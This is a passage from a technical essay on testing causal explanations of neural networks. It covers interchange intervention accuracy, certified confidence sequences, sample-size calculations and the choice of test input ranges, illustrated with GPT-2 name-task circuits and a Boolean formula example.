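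The search found these patterns partly because it could pair any two inputs. In the original data for the names task, the two inputs in a pair differed only in the names, so a necklace was never paired with another object. Even the wider search used only eight objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect larger failures on inputs outside their data, and ask, for example, what would happen if a prompt said Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

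Searching for failures is the best way to find out what an account lacks, but it can't replace measuring the average, because looking at the ten worst pairs out of a million shows little about how often the account fails. In a safety application, though, the worst cases may matter more than the average, since an adversary or a training process can search for them.

A million pairs built from 1,000 bases and 1,000 sources contain much less information than a million independent pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest cautiously counting the combined pairs as 1,000 independent ones. For an IIA test of this design, the standard guarantee then gives a margin of about ±0.043, compared with ±0.0014 for a million independent swaps.

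### Certifying a score for a declared target

Asiaee combines the search for failures with an honest average in a method called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Declare the input distribution, from which the bases come, and the target intervention distribution, from which the sources and the variables to swap come.
2. Choose a score between 0 and 1 for each swap, such as 1 if the network and the account disagree and 0 if they agree.
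3. Draw swaps and keep a running average of the score, with an interval around it that remains valid however often the evaluator looks.
4. Stop when the whole interval lies on one side of the claimed value. To certify an IIA of at least 0.90, for example, the upper end of the interval for disagreement must be at most 0.10.

If the evaluator fixes the number of swaps n beforehand, a simple interval suffices. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average lies within

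$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value. The guarantee fails if the evaluator checks after every hundred swaps and stops as soon as the result looks good. Every check is another chance for a lucky streak to be mistaken for the truth.

A confidence sequence solves this by dividing the permitted error probability among all possible stopping points. Asiaee allots δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) to the check after n swaps. These allotments sum to δ over all n, so the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is at most δ. Allowing a check after every swap widens the interval. With δ = 0.05 and 5,000 swaps, the margin is ±0.046, compared with ±0.019 when the number of swaps is fixed in advance.

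Betting sequences lower the price. For each candidate value m of the true average, the evaluator imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m before each swap. After n swaps, the gambler has

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(B_t-m)\big)$$

where Bₜ is the score of swap t and λₜ is the size and direction of the bet. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the evaluator therefore discards every m against which the gambler has turned 1 unit into 20. The interval consists of the values that remain. When the scores vary little, as they do for a very good account, the gambler gets rich quickly on wrong values and the interval shrinks fast.

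Asiaee tested circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small by measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name each circuit restored. A circuit of 13 attention heads, which are components that move information between words, restored about 97%. Using a confidence sequence based on betting, it took 357 tests to certify that the circuit restored at least 95%, while a simpler confidence sequence still hadn't certified this after 2,000.

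**Sampling likely failures more often.** Suppose the evaluator suspects 1% of the sources of causing failures. About three of them would appear in 300 random swaps. If she instead draws half of her sources from the target distribution and half from the suspicious group, the group makes up 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 50.5% of her draws, or about 150 of the 300. To reweight the results to the target, she multiplies those from suspicious sources by 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and the others by 2. Because half of the draws still come from the target, no weight exceeds 2, so no single result can dominate the average. She may change the suspicious group as she learns more, provided she decides before seeing the next result.

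Sampling that adapts to earlier failures helps to find failures but doesn't necessarily save time. In a comparison on MNIST, adaptive sampling needed a median of 3,800 swaps to certify a good account, while random sampling needed 1,217. Even for showing that a poor account was poor, random sampling had the lower median, 88 swaps against 118, although the adaptive results varied less.

Asiaee notes that the method doesn't guarantee that the chosen score captures the intended sense of a true mechanism. It only solves the problem of estimating a quantity from limited data, and leaves open whether the account captures the causal structure of interest. For example, an evaluator could put an extremely narrow interval around the perfect score of the X2 account.

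For choosing the target, Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of intervention distributions, from weak to strong, because an account can do well on one and badly on another. Several of the MNIST accounts passed the mild test, but none came near 0.90 in the severe one. Reporting a family prevents researchers from presenting only the most flattering setting. However, it leaves readers with several scores to weigh, and off-distribution states may cause part of the failures in the strongest tests. Researchers therefore have to decide which score counts based on the claim they intend to make.

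### How many swaps are enough?

The number of swaps needed depends on whether the aim is to estimate a score or to tell two accounts apart. If two accounts give different predictions on 1% of pairs, the chance that n random swaps include none of these pairs is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Estimating the score takes many more swaps, because the margin of error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

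| Aim, with 95% confidence | Swaps needed |
|---|---|
| Meet at least one pair on which two accounts disagree, if they disagree on 1% of pairs | 299 |
| The same, if they disagree on 0.1% of pairs | 2,995 |
| Estimate a score to within ±0.05, with the number of swaps fixed beforehand | about 740 |
| Estimate a score to within ±0.01, with the number of swaps fixed beforehand | about 18,400 |
| The same for each of 100 candidate alignments, so that the best can be reported | about 41,500 each |
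| Estimate one score to within ±0.01 while checking after every swap, using the simple sequence | about 139,000 |

The row for 100 candidates matters because researchers usually report the best result of a search over layers and word positions. The highest of 100 scores is probably partly luck. The simplest correction, which Asiaee recommends, is to divide the permitted error by the number of candidates.

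Even 18,400 random swaps are a poor way to choose between the two accounts in the first row, because their scores differ by at most 0.01 and intervals of ±0.01 around them would overlap. Testing only pairs on which the accounts disagree takes far fewer swaps. If one account is exactly right, a single such pair refutes the other. If the better account is right on only 80% of these pairs, it has a 97% chance of being right on most of a sample of seven. Random sampling would need about 700 swaps to find seven such pairs.

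Selected pairs show which account is better where the accounts differ, but not how often the difference matters. Their results therefore don't belong in an average over the intended range of inputs unless researchers reweight them.

### A procedure

These policies work best together, because random swaps measure how well an account does over a range and designed pairs show what else could explain the score. The following procedure combines them:

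1. **State the range of cases that the explanation is meant for.** This includes the inputs, how often each kind occurs, which variables the test swaps, and whether inputs that the model gets wrong belong to it. Researchers should do this before they see any scores.
2. **List rival accounts**, at least one coarser and one finer than the proposed account.
3. **Include pairs on which the accounts disagree**, with several different inputs for each kind of pair. At least one kind should require the output to change.
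4. **Report the score by base group and source group**, with an interval and the share of swaps that should change nothing.
5. **State the domain where the account holds**, and test that statement on new inputs.

In the Boolean example, the range is all formulas of the form "(o1 and o2) or o3" that the model answers correctly, with each statement true half the time. The proposed account is that site L carries o3. The coarser rival has a single inner variable, the final answer, located at L. A finer rival is that L carries both o1 and o3. The table shows the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, in that order, as T or F, and the output each account predicts after a swap at L.

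| Base | Source | L carries o3 | L carries the final answer | L carries o1 and o3 | L has no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T T F | F F F | T | F | F | T |
| F F F | T T F | F | T | F | F |
| F T F | T F F | F | F | T | F |
| F F F | F F T | T | T | T | F |

Each column is different, so these four kinds of pair distinguish all four possibilities. The proposed account predicts no change in the output for the first three rows. A site without influence also passes those rows, so only the last row separates the two. A test that used only swaps that should change the output under the proposed account would drop the first three rows, which refute the other rivals.

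For step 4, suppose the network works exactly as the proposed account describes. As before, an input is settled if "o1 and o2" is true and open otherwise. Evenly drawn inputs would then give the following scores.

| Base group | Source group | Share of pairs | Swaps that should change the output | L carries o3 | L carries the final answer | L carries o1 and o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 56% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
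| open | settled | 19% | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| settled | open | 19% | 0% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| settled | settled | 6% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all | all | 100% | 38% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Splitting the inputs into groups shows that the coarser account holds on the open inputs, which make up three quarters of the range. Among these groups, the finer account holds only on the settled inputs, where no swap changes anything. Judged by overall score alone, the finer account would look like a slightly better approximation.

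Random sampling would be enough in this example, since the proposed account and the coarser one disagree on 3 pairs in 16, and 15 random swaps have a 95% chance of including one of them. If only 1% of the inputs were settled, the two accounts would disagree on just under 1% of pairs, and the test would need about 300 random swaps for the same chance of including one. The first two rows of the table of pairs would still reveal the disagreement.

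Some more detailed rival accounts predict the same output as the proposed account on every pair. For example, the statement o3 is true when two particular words in the input match, but L might also record which words they are. Because the predicted outputs never differ, researchers should report that the test didn't distinguish the two accounts.

### Who decides the range?

Choosing test inputs starts with deciding what range they should cover, which measurement can't settle. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method for sorting inputs depends on a prior understanding of the task and works only within that understanding. *MIB* describes a benchmark as a claim about what a field should consider important. In practice, whoever builds the data set usually sets the range, often without stating it.

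The choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Someone studying how GPT-2 small completes simple sentences may reasonably leave out sentences about necklaces and bombs, but someone certifying that a model is safe has to include rare inputs, because those are the ones they most need to check. Redwood Research gives another reason to explain a model's performance on one data set, which is to predict whether it will also do well on a different one. The test inputs then have to include the cases the prediction covers.

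This makes the score depend on the investigators' interests, but only through their choice of cases and weights. The network determines whether each swap gives the predicted result. Two teams that use different ranges of inputs can report scores of 0.81 and 1 for the same account of the same site, and both can be right as long as each states its range. They would disagree about the network only if they got different results for the same base, source and variable.

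A stronger worry is that researchers can choose the range of test inputs to suit the account. If the final-answer account fails on settled inputs, they can claim they only ever meant it to cover open inputs. The narrower claim is true, but presenting it as the original aim hides a failure. Researchers can prevent this by declaring the range before testing. If they narrow it later, they can also report the score on the original range and the share of its inputs that the narrower range keeps.

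People can also choose a range of inputs that doesn't suit their own purpose. For example, a company that tested only short lists would have good evidence for the position account of list lookup. If its customers then gave the model lists of twenty items, the account would often be wrong, even though every reported number was correct. Whether a declared range is suitable is therefore partly an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by comparing the range with the inputs the model actually receives.
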